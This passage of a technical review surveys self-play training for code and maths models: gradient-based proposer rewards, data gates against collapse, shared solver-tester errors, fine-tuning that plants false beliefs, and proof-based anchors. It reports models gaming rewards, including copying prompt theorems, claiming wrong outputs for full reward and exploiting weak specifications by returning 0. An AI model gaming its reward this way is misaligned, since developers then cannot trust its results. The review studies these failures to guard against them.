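where the brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. This number grows with the length of g as well as with its direction, so *CompassPlay* divides out both lengths and uses the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

reward = ⟨g, g_ref⟩ / (‖g‖ ‖g_ref‖)

The reward is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. In a model with two parameters and a reference gradient of (3, 4), a task with gradient (3, 4) has a dot product of 25 and a cosine of 1. A task with gradient (10, 0) has a larger dot product, 30, but a cosine of only 0.6. The dot product would favour the second task only because its gradient is longer. In a comparison with one run for each version, the cosine gave 58.3% on coding and the dot product gave 56.0%.

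The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B for 200 steps. The reference set was 32 mathematics problems with solutions, which the proposer never saw. A task still earned the reward only if it was solved on some but not all attempts. The next table gives average accuracy, in percent, on three coding and five mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Coding | Mathematics | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
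| None | 46.6 | 40.5 | – |
| Answerer only | 55.0 | 48.0 | 70 |
| Absolute Zero's reward | 56.9 | 47.7 | 71 |
| CompassPlay | 58.4 | 50.4 | 95 |

Most of the improvement came from training the answerer. Coding accuracy rose by 8.4 points without a reward for the proposer. Adding Absolute Zero's proposer reward raised it by another 1.9 points but did not improve mathematics. CompassPlay beat the answerer-only results by 3.4 points in coding and 2.3 in mathematics. The answerer-only results come from a single run, while the other two methods had three runs each.

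CompassPlay's lead over Absolute Zero's reward is more certain on coding than on mathematics, where the lead was 2.7 points and the standard deviation across CompassPlay's three runs was 2.9. CompassPlay also used a third more computing time. When both methods had 69 GPU-hours, its lead was 1.0 point on coding and 0.7 on mathematics, and when both had 40, it was behind on both subjects. The reference solutions also gave CompassPlay outside information about mathematics that the other method didn't have.

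A system called SOAR takes a more direct approach by training a copy of the model on new tasks and measuring how much it improves. In CompassPlay's reimplementation, each step required 16 short training runs but produced only two to four different reward values for 256 tasks. The reimplementation was run once, used 109 GPU-hours and ended at 42.2% on coding, below the untrained model. SOAR's code wasn't public and the reimplementation departed from the original in five ways, so this result is better evidence of how much compute the method needs than of how well it could work.

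The gradient reward also created a new shortcut. In a second experiment, the proposer wrote theorems for a model that proves them in Lean 4, a language whose proofs a computer can check. Each prompt showed a theorem the model had already proved, and its proof supplied the reference gradient. The simplest way to match the gradient was to repeat the theorem. By the 75th iteration, 96% of the eligible new theorems were near-copies of the ones in their prompts, compared with under 1% for a reward based on difficulty alone.

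Multiplying the cosine by a novelty factor nearly stopped the copying. The factor is 1 − J, where J is the number of distinct tokens that the two theorems share divided by the number that appear in either. At the checkpoints examined, the share of theorems that only renamed things fell from 77.5% to 1.0%. With the novelty factor, the method proved as many target theorems in 93 iterations as the difficulty reward did in 150, and used 40% less computing time. By iteration 150 the totals were nearly equal, at 2,031 of 3,323 with the novelty factor and 2,010 with the difficulty reward, in one run per method. A tester that saw its reference tests and was rewarded for resembling them would have the same incentive to copy.

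### A model that sets and answers its own questions

A proposer's reward can favour certain tasks but can't keep a bad task out of training. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested how much that matters by separating the rewards from the *data gate*, the rule that decides which generated tasks may enter training.

Qwen3-4B-Base played both roles. As proposer, it wrote a Python function and an input. As answerer, it predicted the program's output 16 times per task. GRPO updated the model for both roles. When the gate was on, a task entered the training pool only if the program ran without an error and gave the same output twice. When the gate was off, every response the system could parse entered the pool.

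Each role's reward came in two versions. The *grounded* version compared answers with the program's actual output, while the *intrinsic* version used only the model's own answers and claimed outputs. The answerer's intrinsic reward for an answer was the share of the 16 answers that agreed with it. The proposer earned 1 minus the success rate, and in the intrinsic version an answer succeeded if it matched the output the proposer had claimed. An intrinsic proposer could therefore earn the full reward by claiming a wrong output that no answer matched.

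In this experiment, unlike in a contest between a solver and a tester, the program is the question and its output is the correct answer, so running it gives a complete answer key. Running a solver's program doesn't show what the correct output should be. A gate that runs everything twice would remove unstable test inputs, but it would not catch a verifier's test that expects the wrong output. The experiment is evidence about bad training data in self-play generally, but its numbers don't carry over to loops such as ACE or CURE.

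Pu and colleagues ran seven of the eight possible combinations, leaving out the gated one with an intrinsic proposer and a grounded answerer. They repeated all seven in a small artificial language that the model had never seen. It has 15 operators and two whole-number variables, and an expression such as ADD(x, MAX(y, 2)) always has the same value for the same x and y. The table gives the share of correct predictions, which before training was about 0.14 for Python and 0.53 for the small language.

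| Gate | Proposer's reward | Answerer's reward | Python | Small language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | grounded | grounded | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| on | grounded | intrinsic | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| on | intrinsic | intrinsic | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| off | grounded | grounded | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| off | intrinsic | grounded | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| off | grounded | intrinsic | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| off | intrinsic | intrinsic | 0.007 | 0.18 |

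On Python, the gate affected accuracy far more than the rewards did. A gated model that was never told whether its answers were right still reached 0.67 accuracy at predicting outputs, only four points below the fully grounded version. Removing the gate cut accuracy to 0.007 or less under every reward, well below the untrained model. The ungated models also collapsed on benchmarks for predicting inputs and writing code.

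### Two routes to collapse

The first route runs through agreement. Suppose 16 answers predict what program B returns for [3, 8, 5] with n = 5. The correct prediction is 1, because B counts only the 3, but ten of the answers say 2 and six say 1. The two rewards then lead to opposite updates:

| Answer | Intrinsic reward | Relative score in GRPO | Grounded reward | Relative score in GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
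| 2 (ten answers, wrong) | 10/16 | +0.77 | 0 | −0.77 |
| 1 (six answers, right) | 6/16 | −1.29 | 1 | +1.29 |

The intrinsic reward favors agreement, so training makes a wrong answer more likely when more answers share it. Once all 16 answers agree, each earns the full reward and the relative scores are all zero, so the reward can't correct the model. Pu and colleagues track this problem by subtracting the answerer's true accuracy from its agreement reward. In both ungated runs with an intrinsic answerer, this gap reached about 1.0 within roughly 200 steps, which means the answers agreed almost completely and were almost all wrong.

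Bad tasks earned high rewards and so had a large influence. Pu and colleagues found that agreement was easiest to reach on tasks whose program had no definite output. Such tasks have no correct answer to compete with the popular one.

The second route affects answerers with a grounded reward. Without the gate, the proposer produced Python programs whose output depended on side effects, on how Python displays decimal numbers, or on the random order in which it stores some collections. A reasonable prediction can fail to match such a program's output, so the reward stops being informative. The proposer's reward, as printed, encourages such programs, because a task that is never answered correctly earns the maximum of 1, whereas it would earn 0 under Absolute Zero's rule.

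The small language separates the two routes because its outputs are never ambiguous. In that language, the ungated runs with a grounded answerer stayed near their starting level, while those with an intrinsic answerer still fell, to 0.38 and 0.18. Agreement can therefore ruin training even without ambiguous programs. Because the grounded runs did not collapse, the paper's broadest claim, that no reward is enough without a gate, holds for Python but not for the small language.

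Pu and colleagues conclude that a grounded answerer doesn't need the gate when the interpreter has only one possible output. That seems right for stability but is less clear for learning. With both rewards grounded, the model scored 0.61 with the gate and 0.50 without it. That difference is only suggestive, because each score in the small language comes from 150 questions and has a standard error of about four points. The gated runs' gains over the untrained model are also modest.

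### Why a better proposer made things worse

When the gate was off and the answerer was intrinsic, Python accuracy collapsed faster with a grounded proposer reward than with an intrinsic one. Pu and colleagues call this the *Grounded Proposer Paradox* and argue that a grounded proposer concentrates on clean, well-structured programs, where the answers converge most easily.

The explanation is incomplete, because the gate also restricts training to clean programs, yet the same pair of rewards reached 0.67 with the gate on. If clean programs were the quickest way to false agreement, admitting only clean programs should have made the problem worse. An answerer that said 0 every time would also earn full agreement on valid programs, so the reward still allows this bad solution when the gate is on. The gate seems to keep training from reaching that solution, at least for the several hundred steps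 of these runs.

The paradox also rests on a difference in speed between just two Python runs, which ended equally badly. In the small language, the run with the grounded proposer ended higher, at 0.38 against 0.18. Without repeated runs, it is unclear how much the timing varies, so the safer conclusion is that grounding the proposer didn't protect an ungrounded answerer.

### How much leakage the loop survives

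Pu and colleagues then made the gate leak. Valid tasks always got through, and each invalid one got through with probability ε. Both rewards were intrinsic. The paper reports these late-training values:

| Leak rate ε | Gap between agreement and accuracy in training | Accuracy on Python output prediction | Accuracy on a mixed set of benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 | 0.674 | 0.619 |
| 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.668 | – |
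| 0.20 | – | 0.651 | – |
| 0.40 | – | 0.004 | 0.329 |
| 0.70 | – | – | 0.305 |

The training signal deteriorated long before the test results did. At a leak of 5%, the gap nearly tripled while accuracy barely moved. Accuracy on output prediction fell to almost nothing somewhere between 20% and 40%. Benchmark scores alone would have given a developer little warning, but the gap showed the problem early. Measuring the gap requires true outputs, but only for monitoring, not for the reward.

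Pu and colleagues place a third threshold near 70%, where the mixed score fell below its starting value of 0.316. They argue that the mixed score hides the collapse at 40%, since 0.329 is still slightly above that run's starting value of 0.313. But the run with a strict gate reached 0.619, so about 95% of the gain in mixed score was already gone at 40%. A reader would miss the collapse only by comparing the score with the untrained model's and not with the gated model's.

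These thresholds are specific to this proposer, because ε describes the gate and not the pool of proposed tasks. If half of the proposed tasks are invalid, a leak of 40% makes 29% of the admitted tasks invalid. If 90% are invalid, the share is 78%. The proposer also changes as it trains on the tasks the gate admits. Pu and colleagues suggest that this feedback explains why the loop failed at a leak that should be harmless according to theory for a fixed set of tasks.

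With a strict gate, under 1% of the proposer's output was eligible for the pool late in training. The fully grounded run improved quickly for about 160 steps, more slowly until about step 440 while it reused old tasks, and then stagnated. Admitting some invalid tasks didn't help. Eligibility stayed flat up to a leak of 20% and rose only where training had collapsed, so Pu and colleagues attribute the shortage to the difficulty of finding tasks at the right level, not to the gate.

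Pu and colleagues also tried opening the gate later, with no leak for the first 150 steps and a 5% leak after that. This run stayed close to the strict one until step 400, then dropped to 0.420 at step 450, when the strict run was at 0.674. They take this as evidence that a leak does harm even after training has stabilized. But the run with a 5% leak from the start finished at 0.668, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. The late drop may be ordinary variation between runs. If so, some of the smaller differences in the leak experiment may be too. They recommend keeping the gate strict and addressing the shortage of new tasks in other ways, such as occasionally adding problems from outside the loop.

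## Mistakes that both roles share

As noted earlier, a model that misreads "at most n" as "less than n" can write program B as solver and then, as verifier, write a test that B passes and A fails. Neither role has gamed a reward, so the remedies for gaming and collusion don't help. Opposed rewards would lead the verifier to choose harder inputs, but it would mispredict their outputs in the same way. A strict data gate would also let program B through.

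When the solver and the test adversary misread a problem in the same way, only disagreement between programs can reveal the mistake. If 3% of the solver's programs follow the correct reading, a batch of 16 has a 61% chance of containing none of them, and the tests then don't reveal the mistake. In the other batches, a program that follows the correct reading fails tests that the misreading programs pass, so it looks like the faulty one.

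The solver and the tester can come to share a mistake in two ways. The tester may read a faulty program and copy its behaviour into the expected outputs, or both roles may have learned the same misreading in training. Most of the evidence concerns the first.

### Tests that copy the code

In *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had eleven models write tests from a task description and a program. When the program was correct, 73.9% of the tests were correct, compared with 47.1% when it was faulty. With the description alone, the figure was about 72%, so a faulty program lowered accuracy far more than a correct one raised it. Replacing a correct program with a faulty one lowered accuracy by 17.1 points when the programs came from elsewhere, but by only 8.5 points when the model had written both. The results varied widely around the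 average, and these models are now old.

Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024), in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, tested whether models judge tests by what the code does or by what it should do. They showed models Java code and a correct test, and asked whether the test's expected result was right. With the whole class in view, GPT-5-mini accepted 92% of the correct tests when the code was correct but only 65% when it contained an injected fault. Four older models showed the same pattern, with drops of 7 to 16 points. Warning one of them that the code might be buggy made little difference. When the models wrote tests instead of judging them, the code was always correct, so the paper gives only indirect evidence that generated tests follow faulty code.

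The 2026 study by Konstantinou and colleagues provides direct evidence of shared mistakes. As noted earlier, the detection rate was 14% for tests written after the code and 25% for tests written from the task description alone. For each task, they used the wrong program that failed the fewest benchmark tests, excluding programs that crashed, so the faults are ones that a check for crashes is likely to miss.

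Adding the program to the description lowered detection by 13.2 points on average even in a new conversation, where the model had not just written the program. Giving the model the description along with the program raised detection by only 1.9 points over the program alone. Asking the model to summarize the code, reason step by step or check its own tests still left detection 13 to 16 points lower than with the description alone. Tests written from the description alone often triggered the fewest faults but detected the most, which is further evidence that wrong expected outputs explain the gap.

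The "independent" tests in this comparison came from the same model in a fresh conversation. The 25% therefore measures what a tester gains by not seeing the code, but any misreading that the model brings to both jobs remains. Good inputs don't solve this either. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) reports that generated test suites detected at most about 30% of faults, even with inputs known to trigger them and an explicit description of the intended behaviour.

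Wrong tests can also last a long time. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) injected faults into 145 past changes to three Python libraries, keeping only faults that the projects' own tests missed. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote tests from the faulty code. Depending on the library, 8% to 17% of these tests enforced the fault by passing on the faulty code and failing on the correct code. Only 2.4% to 4.8% did the reverse. The imbalance arises partly because the model revised each test until it passed on the given code, as many test-generation tools do.

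Charoosaei and colleagues then followed the fault-enforcing tests through later changes to each library. Between 83% and 91% still enforced their fault at the end, and nearly all the rest stopped because somebody had rewritten the faulty lines. Old tests archived in a training loop may also keep enforcing faults.

### A loop with known mistakes

Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026), in *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, studied the second route, in which the mistake is already in the model. They define a false belief as a wrong rule that the model's answers follow consistently. They tracked four false beliefs in Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model. Two were natural errors about Python, and the other two were misreadings of English that they planted by fine-tuning, in a strong and a weak version.

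| Wrong rule | Example | Right answer | Answer by the wrong rule | Share of answers before self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python rounds halves away from zero | `round(54.5)` | 54 | 55 | 61% |
| Python's division and remainder cut towards zero | `-7 % 3` | 2 | −1 | 41% |
| "The k-th smallest" counts from 0 | [3, 8, 5], k = 2 | 5 | 8 | 99–100%, planted |
| "At most n" means less than n | [3, 8, 5], n = 5 | 2 | 1 | 92% or 75%, planted |

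The loop resembles the proposer and answerer loops of the previous section more than it resembles ACE. Each round begins with 3,000 requests for tasks. For the two misreadings, the model writes a one-sentence specification, a program that implements it and one call to that program. It then sees only the specification and the call, and predicts the output eight times. The loop keeps a task if one to seven of the eight answers match the answer key, and fine-tunes the model on up to two of the matching solutions.

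Chauhan and colleagues varied where the key came from. In one version, the computer ran the model's own program. In another, the model as it was before planting wrote a second program for the same specification, and the computer ran that program on the same call. A control version used the model's own programs but left out tasks about the two misreadings. The next table gives the share of correct answers on "at most n" problems after three rounds, using lists that contain n.

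| Run | Before self-play | Key from the model's own code | No relevant tasks | Key from the unplanted copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong planting, first run | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.58 |
| Strong planting, second run | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Weak planting, first run | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.23 |
| Weak planting, second run | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.29 |

When the model's own code supplied the answer key, the correct share never rose above 0.03. Chauhan and colleagues audited three rounds of tasks, and all 1,302 keys they could check followed the wrong reading. They acknowledge that their setup nearly guaranteed this result. They had planted the misreading in both the model's programs and its answers, so running the programs could only confirm it.

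The model can give the old wrong answer less often without becoming more accurate. In the strongly planted runs with the model's own key, the share of old wrong answers fell from about 0.92 to 0.81 only because the model switched to other wrong answers.

The same loop corrected the errors about Python. When the answer keys came from running the code, the share of answers using the wrong rounding rule fell from about 61% to 4% in both runs, and the share using the wrong division rule fell from about 41% to 10% and 6%. Without relevant tasks, the rounding error still appeared in 37% and 56% of answers, and the division error in 33% and 39%. Running the code settles these cases because they depend on what Python does, not on what a specification means.

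### Three conditions for a correction

To explain these results, Chauhan and colleagues give three conditions for training to correct a wrong rule directly. For a given task, let y be the right answer, b the answer given by the wrong rule, κ the answer key, and h the number of the eight sampled answers that match κ.

1. **The model writes a relevant task.** The wrong rule must give the wrong answer, so b ≠ y. For "at most n", the list has to contain n.
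2. **The key is right.** This means κ = y. If κ = b instead, training on the task reinforces the error.
3. **The solver sometimes finds the answer.** At least one sampled answer must match the key, but not all of them, so 1 ≤ h ≤ 7.

The conditions can fail in very different ways, as the first round shows. These figures come from the first run with strong planting and the first run on the Python errors. The second column counts only the tasks whose keys the audit could check.

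| Wrong rule and source of the key | Keys checked | Keys that were right | Tasks that entered training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "At most n", model's own code | 431 | 0% | 22, of which 21 had the wrong key |
| "At most n", unplanted copy | 431 | 88% | 9 |
| "The k-th smallest", unplanted copy | 428 | 92% | 1 |
| Rounding, execution | 60 | 100% | 33 |
| Division, execution | 128 | 100% | 92 |

With the unplanted copy's key, the third condition most limited how many tasks entered training. If every answer had an independent 3% chance of being right, about 22% of the "at most n" tasks would have had at least one match. Only about 2% entered training, so the model's rare correct answers were probably concentrated on a few tasks.

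The number of useful tasks can grow as the error weakens. In the first strongly planted run, the count went from 9 to 38 to 76, and the correct share reached 0.58. In the second, the count went from 17 to 25 to 24, and the correct share reached 0.28. The run that started with fewer useful tasks improved more, so a developer can't use early counts to predict how quickly an error will disappear.

The indexing error shows that the third condition can almost entirely block a correction. After planting, the model counted from 0 in at least 99% of its answers. The unplanted copy usually supplied the right key, but the solver's answers almost never matched it. In the first strongly planted run, six rounds of training included only 73 tasks on the k-th smallest item, and the error fell from 1.00 to 0.96. The same difficulty would arise with GRPO, and a proposer trained with Absolute Zero's reward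 might stop writing such tasks.

In one later run, however, the indexing error fell to 0.90 after four rounds and 0.61 after five. When the drop began, training had included only eight relevant tasks, two of them with the wrong key. The number of useful tasks then rose to 42 and 133 per round. Chauhan and colleagues could not explain why this run differed from an almost identical one.

Errors can also shift without direct training. In one control run on the Python errors, the rounding error fell from 0.61 to 0.37 even though no training task exposed it. The three conditions therefore describe only direct correction.

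### When a correction creates a new mistake

With the unplanted copy's key, the first strongly planted run reached 88% correct on "at most n" problems after six rounds, but every list in that measurement contained n. The model got worse on lists without n, where the old misreading gave the right answer. Its answers on those lists were too high 7% of the time before self-play, 38% after three rounds and 46% after six.

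The model had begun to count the nearest value above n when n itself was missing. In one case it counted 17 among the prices that were at most 16. Chauhan and colleagues call this a *replacement rule*. Written as a program, it would look like this:

```python
def count_f(items, n):
    limit = min((x for x in items if x >= n), default=n)
    return sum(1 for x in items if x <= limit)
```

Program F finds the smallest item that is at least n and counts everything up to it. The next table compares it with programs A and B.

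| List, with n = 5 | A, correct | B, old misreading | F, replacement rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 8, 5] | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| [3, 8, 4] | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| [3, 6, 8] | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| [3, 4] | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A test suite written to catch program B would use lists like the first one. F passes all of them, so it would look like a successful repair if only the original error were tested. Exposing F requires a list that lacks n but contains something larger, which B handles correctly.

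The model didn't follow program F exactly. After three rounds in the first strongly planted run, it overcounted in 78% of answers when the next larger value in the list was n + 1, 31% when that value was n + 2, and 26% when it was further away. It never overcounted when the list had nothing above n, so it had not simply learned to add one. Overcounting rose in all four runs with the unplanted copy's key and in none of the runs with the other two keys.

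Chauhan and colleagues suggest three causes that their data can't separate. First, only 4 of the 10,924 "at most n" training tasks used a list without n, so A and F fitted nearly all the corrections equally well. Second, the filter checked only the final answer. Of the 840 explanations used in training, 11% listed a value above the limit and still arrived at the right count, and 29% began with the old misreading. Third, every planted example had n in the list, so the model may have learned to expect it there.

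The Python errors had similar but less consistent effects. The remainder of −90 divided by 9 is 0, but models trained with execution keys often answered 9. They gave the divisor in 29% to 38% of such cases, compared with 10% before training. In one of the two runs, this made the model less accurate on exact remainders than it had been before training. A control model never trained on a relevant task also picked up some of this habit, so the corrections can't be the only cause. A replacement rule for rounding appeared in only one run, and none appeared for whole-number division.

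### Asking for the missing cases

Chauhan and colleagues tried to fix this in two runs by changing half of the requests on "at most n" to ask for lists that don't contain n. The model wrote 2,068 tasks in response. They could check 2,061 of them, and every list in those tasks contained n.

The model had often moved the request into the specification instead. In some specifications, it assumed that no value was equal to n and then supplied a list that included n. In others, it changed the definition, for example by adding that the cap itself does not count. With that clause, the right answer for [3, 8, 5] with n = 5 is 1, so any program that follows the specification gives the same answer as the misreading. A better key can't help in these cases because the task itself has changed.

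The error went unnoticed during training because Chauhan and colleagues used an indirect test to find the tasks they wanted. "Less than n" and "at most n" give the same count when n is absent from the list, so they assumed that n was absent whenever the model's program and the unplanted copy's program agreed. The altered specifications also made the programs agree. The second run trained on 51 to 83 such tasks per round, even though the model already solved them every time. A one-line check for n in the list would have rejected them all.

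Both runs corrected the original misreading more slowly than the ordinary runs did, reaching 0.14 and 0.10 after three rounds instead of 0.58 and 0.28. But neither trained on any lists without n, so the remedy remains untested.

Chauhan and colleagues gave the same requests to the unplanted model to find out how much of this came from the planting. The unplanted model left n out of the list in 46 of 170 checkable tasks (27%), so the planting explains why the planted model never did. The planting did not cause the altered specifications, because the unplanted model also added conditions or redefinitions to more than half of the tasks in which n was still in the list.

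### How far the results carry

The experiment used one model with four billion parameters, and most settings had only two runs. The unplanted copy's key beat both alternatives in all four comparisons, which is good evidence for the direction of the effect. Its size is much less certain, because two runs with the same planted model ended at 0.28 and 0.58. The six-round results and the late drop in the indexing error each come from a single run. The model also predicted outputs instead of writing solutions. Results might differ with larger models or longer training.

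A developer should expect a smaller improvement than the one reported, because Chauhan and colleagues knew which misreadings they had planted and had the keys written by a copy that they knew was free of them. They therefore describe the improvement as an upper bound. On tasks involving the k-th smallest item, even that copy sometimes counted from 0, which made 5% to 8% of its keys wrong in the strongly planted runs and 26% to 34% in the weakly planted ones.

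Using a different model to write the key should help a developer who doesn't know the first model's errors, but different models also share mistakes. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, majority votes among three or five programs achieved only 43% to 44% of the reliability gain expected if the programs had failed independently. The figure was below 30% when all the programs came from one model. Ron and colleagues found that failures concentrated in a few kinds of bug that recurred across coding agents, models and programming languages. The model writing the key may therefore share the errors that matter most.

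### What the conditions imply for crash-only signals

Nobody has yet run this experiment on a loop like ACE, so the following is inferred from the three conditions and ACE's rules. For the "at most n" misreading, the second condition fails on every adversarial input, because ACE checks these runs only for crashes and timeouts, and program B neither crashes nor times out.

Only the ground-truth tests could directly correct the misreading, and they may not be enough when every candidate shares it. Huang and colleagues require a pass rate of only 80%, so program B qualifies if just one test in five has n in the list. Copies of B then enter the training data and reinforce the error, because there is no correct program to outrank them. Chauhan and colleagues' filter would have dropped a task that no sampled answer solved.

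A crash can expose a misreading in some cases. Suppose a solver that counts from 0 writes these two programs for the k-th smallest item:

```python
def kth_g(items, k):
    return sorted(items)[k]

def kth_h(items, k):
    return sorted(items)[min(k, len(items) - 1)]
```

For [3, 8, 5] with k = 3, program G reads past the end of the list and crashes, while a correct program returns 8. An adversary that tries the largest legal k therefore meets the first condition, and the crash contradicts the misreading. The third condition still applies, because if all 16 candidates are copies of G, they all crash and ACE discards the input as probably illegal.

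Program H shows how a replacement rule could arise here. It also returns 8 for k = 3, so it passes the input that exposed G, and it never crashes on legal input. But it returns 5 instead of 3 for k = 1. The adversary's inputs can't distinguish H from a correct program, so only a test with the right expected output would expose the error.

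## Keeping the loop tied to correct answers

A model that counts from 0 can't supply the expected output that would expose program H. A training loop therefore needs an *anchor*, a source of correct answers that doesn't depend on how the model tends to answer. The table compares five anchors.

| Anchor | What it supplies | Main cost | What it stops | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground-truth tests | right outputs for a few inputs | working out each output | wrong answers on those inputs | faults on other inputs, stored answers |
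| Reference program | the right output for any legal input | one trusted solution per problem | a verifier's wrong predictions | faults in the reference program |
| Second implementation | a second opinion on any input | another program per problem | mistakes that only one author makes | mistakes that both authors make |
| Properties of a correct output | a check that needs no expected output | finding useful rules for each problem | outputs that break a rule | wrong outputs that obey every rule |
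| Formal verification | a guarantee for every legal input | a specification and a proof | any departure from the specification | a weak or wrong specification |

Ground-truth tests take work for every input, while a reference program takes work only once per problem, which matters in a loop that keeps generating new inputs. In ACE, Huang and colleagues require a program to pass 80% of the ground-truth tests, but this filter doesn't show whether the program is correct on the adversary's new inputs. In Code-A1, Wang and colleagues can score a program on any new input because a reference program supplies the output.

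A second implementation takes less work because another model can write it, but it is less reliable. Chauhan and colleagues used the unplanted copy of their model for this, and it made two kinds of error. On "at most n" tasks, every wrong key in the rounds they audited was a crash, because the copy's program treated plain numbers as objects with a price. No sampled answer matched a crash, so these tasks never entered training. On "k-th smallest" tasks, the copy sometimes counted from 0 and returned a plausible wrong number, which the solver could match and learn. Plausible wrong keys are therefore a bigger concern for developers than crashes.

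Properties can catch wrong answers without an expected output. In the counting problem, adding n to the list must raise the count by one. Program B fails this check on every list, whether or not the list already contained n. A program that returns the length of the list passes this check but fails a second one, which requires the count to stay the same when n + 1 is added. Program E, which counts 5.5 as at most 5, passes both checks on any list. A model that misreads "at most n" as "less than n" would also get the first property wrong, requiring the count to stay the same when n is added.

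### Proofs in place of tests

*Propose, Solve, Verify* (PSV), released in December 2025 and presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, replaces tests with proofs. Alex Wilf and colleagues used Verus, a tool that checks proofs about Rust programs. The solver receives a formal specification instead of a problem in English. The specification has *preconditions* that a legal input must meet and *postconditions* that the output must meet. The solver writes a program and the annotations Verus needs to prove that the program meets the specification.

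The starting specifications come from three collections. Dafny2Verus has 274 problems, obtained with the method that Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck (2024), in *AlphaVerus*, developed for translating programs from Dafny, another verification language. The other two are Verus versions of MBPP, with 78 problems, and HumanEval, with 85 functions. Each round has four steps:

1. The solver makes ten attempts at every specification collected so far, and Verus checks each attempt.
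2. The trainer fine-tunes the original model on at most one verified program per specification.
3. PSV labels each specification by the share of attempts that succeeded: easy at 80% or more, medium from 20% to 80%, hard below 20%, and impossible at zero.
4. The proposer sees 12 labelled examples, three from each class, and writes new specifications. A quarter of the requests ask for each class.

The proposer adapts only through changes to the examples and labels in its prompt, not through training on reward. Verus also keeps every unproved program out of the solver's training data.

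Verus is *sound*, so any program it accepts meets the specification. But it isn't *complete*, so it may reject a correct program because it cannot finish the proof. Wilf and colleagues therefore chose supervised fine-tuning, which just leaves wrongly rejected programs out of the training data. GRPO would make the model less likely to write them.

Training Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct, a small open model, took about 24 hours on one machine with eight graphics processors. The next table gives pass@1 in percent, averaged over five runs. The AlphaVerus row shows results from prompting without training or tree search. "Seeds only" means the same repeated fine-tuning without new specifications.

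| Method | Starting specifications | Dafny2Verus | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaVerus | – | 24.1 | 6.5 | 7.2 |
| Seeds only | Dafny2Verus | – | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| PSV | Dafny2Verus | – | 25.3 | 16.2 |
| Seeds only | the benchmark's own | 34.5 | 3.8 | 5.6 |
| PSV | the benchmark's own | 65.6 | 36.8 | 19.1 |

The paper's main result, a gain of up to 9.6 times, compares PSV's 36.8% on MBPP with the baseline's 3.8%. That baseline is unusually weak. It learned from only 78 specifications and scored below plain prompting. With ten attempts per problem, PSV's advantage over it shrinks to 2.4 times. The rows that start from Dafny2Verus are a better guide to general ability, because the model never practised on the test specifications. In those rows, PSV scores 2.3 times as high as the baseline on MBPP and 1.5 times as high on HumanEval.

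More specifications helped on some tasks. When Wilf and colleagues raised the number of specifications per round from 4,000 to 32,000, the MBPP score for the run that started from Dafny2Verus rose from 21.8% to 32.0%, but the HumanEval score stayed at about 14%. Spreading a fixed number over more rounds also helped. On Dafny2Verus, the score with 1,000 new specifications was 21.0% in one round and 42.3% when they were spread over five. Part of this gain may come from repetition, since the solver retries all the old specifications every round.

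The ablations remove one component at a time. The MBPP and HumanEval scores again come from models that started with Dafny2Verus.

| Version | Dafny2Verus | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full PSV | 65.6 | 25.3 | 16.2 |
| Training on unverified programs too | 31.8 | 11.3 | 7.8 |
| No difficulty labels in the prompt | 60.2 | 23.0 | 13.8 |
| Same examples in every prompt | 55.0 | 20.3 | 14.3 |

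Without verified solutions, the new specifications brought almost no benefit, as the MBPP score fell to about the seeds-only baseline and the HumanEval score fell below it. The difficulty labels mattered much less, perhaps because the proposer followed them only loosely. The solver succeeded on 55% of attempts at specifications meant to be easy and 36% at those meant to be hard. Changing the examples mattered more on Dafny2Verus and MBPP, and gave the solver 2.26 times as many solvable specifications.

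### When the specification is weak or wrong

PSV also checks each new specification before passing it to the solver. It runs Verus on the specification with a placeholder program that Verus is set to accept without proof, so the check finds malformed specifications without a solution. Only 47.7% of the distinct specifications passed, and rejecting the others early saved about half the computing time for solving. But the check can't detect trivial specifications. If the preconditions contradict each other, no input is legal, so every program counts as correct. PSV would label such a specification easy and could train on a meaningless solution.

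A specification in PSV can't misstate the problem, because there is no English problem statement for it to contradict. If the proposer writes x < n, program B is the correct answer. Misstatements become possible when someone wants a program for a task described in words.

*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *strong* specifications, which allow exactly one output for every legal input, from *weak* ones, which allow more than one for some input. Two programs that satisfy a specification but return different outputs for the same input prove that it is weak. For example, A and B both satisfy the earlier specification, "The result lies between 0 and the length of the list", but return different answers for [3, 8, 5] with n = 5. To prove that a specification is strong, the tool has Dafny show, from the specification alone, that two calls with the same input must return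 equal outputs.

Of 3,910 specifications from two benchmarks, 3,323 (85%) were weak. Even in one group that a benchmark had labelled strong, 70.2% were weak. One weak specification, for a program that counts the rungs a ladder needs, required only that the result not be negative. A program that always returns 0 therefore passed on an input for which the original program returned 462. A weak specification isn't always a mistake, since some problems have several right answers. Strong specifications can also be wrong, like the one with x < n.

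A solver can learn to exploit weak specifications. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a 7B model by GRPO, using Dafny to check its output, and the average reward on held-out tasks rose from 2.2% to 58.1%. Among the five held-out tasks with logged outputs, Tan found one that required only a result of at least 0, and the model returned 0. In another, the specification included a function that computed the answer, and the model called it. Five tasks are too few to show how much of the gain came from such shortcuts.

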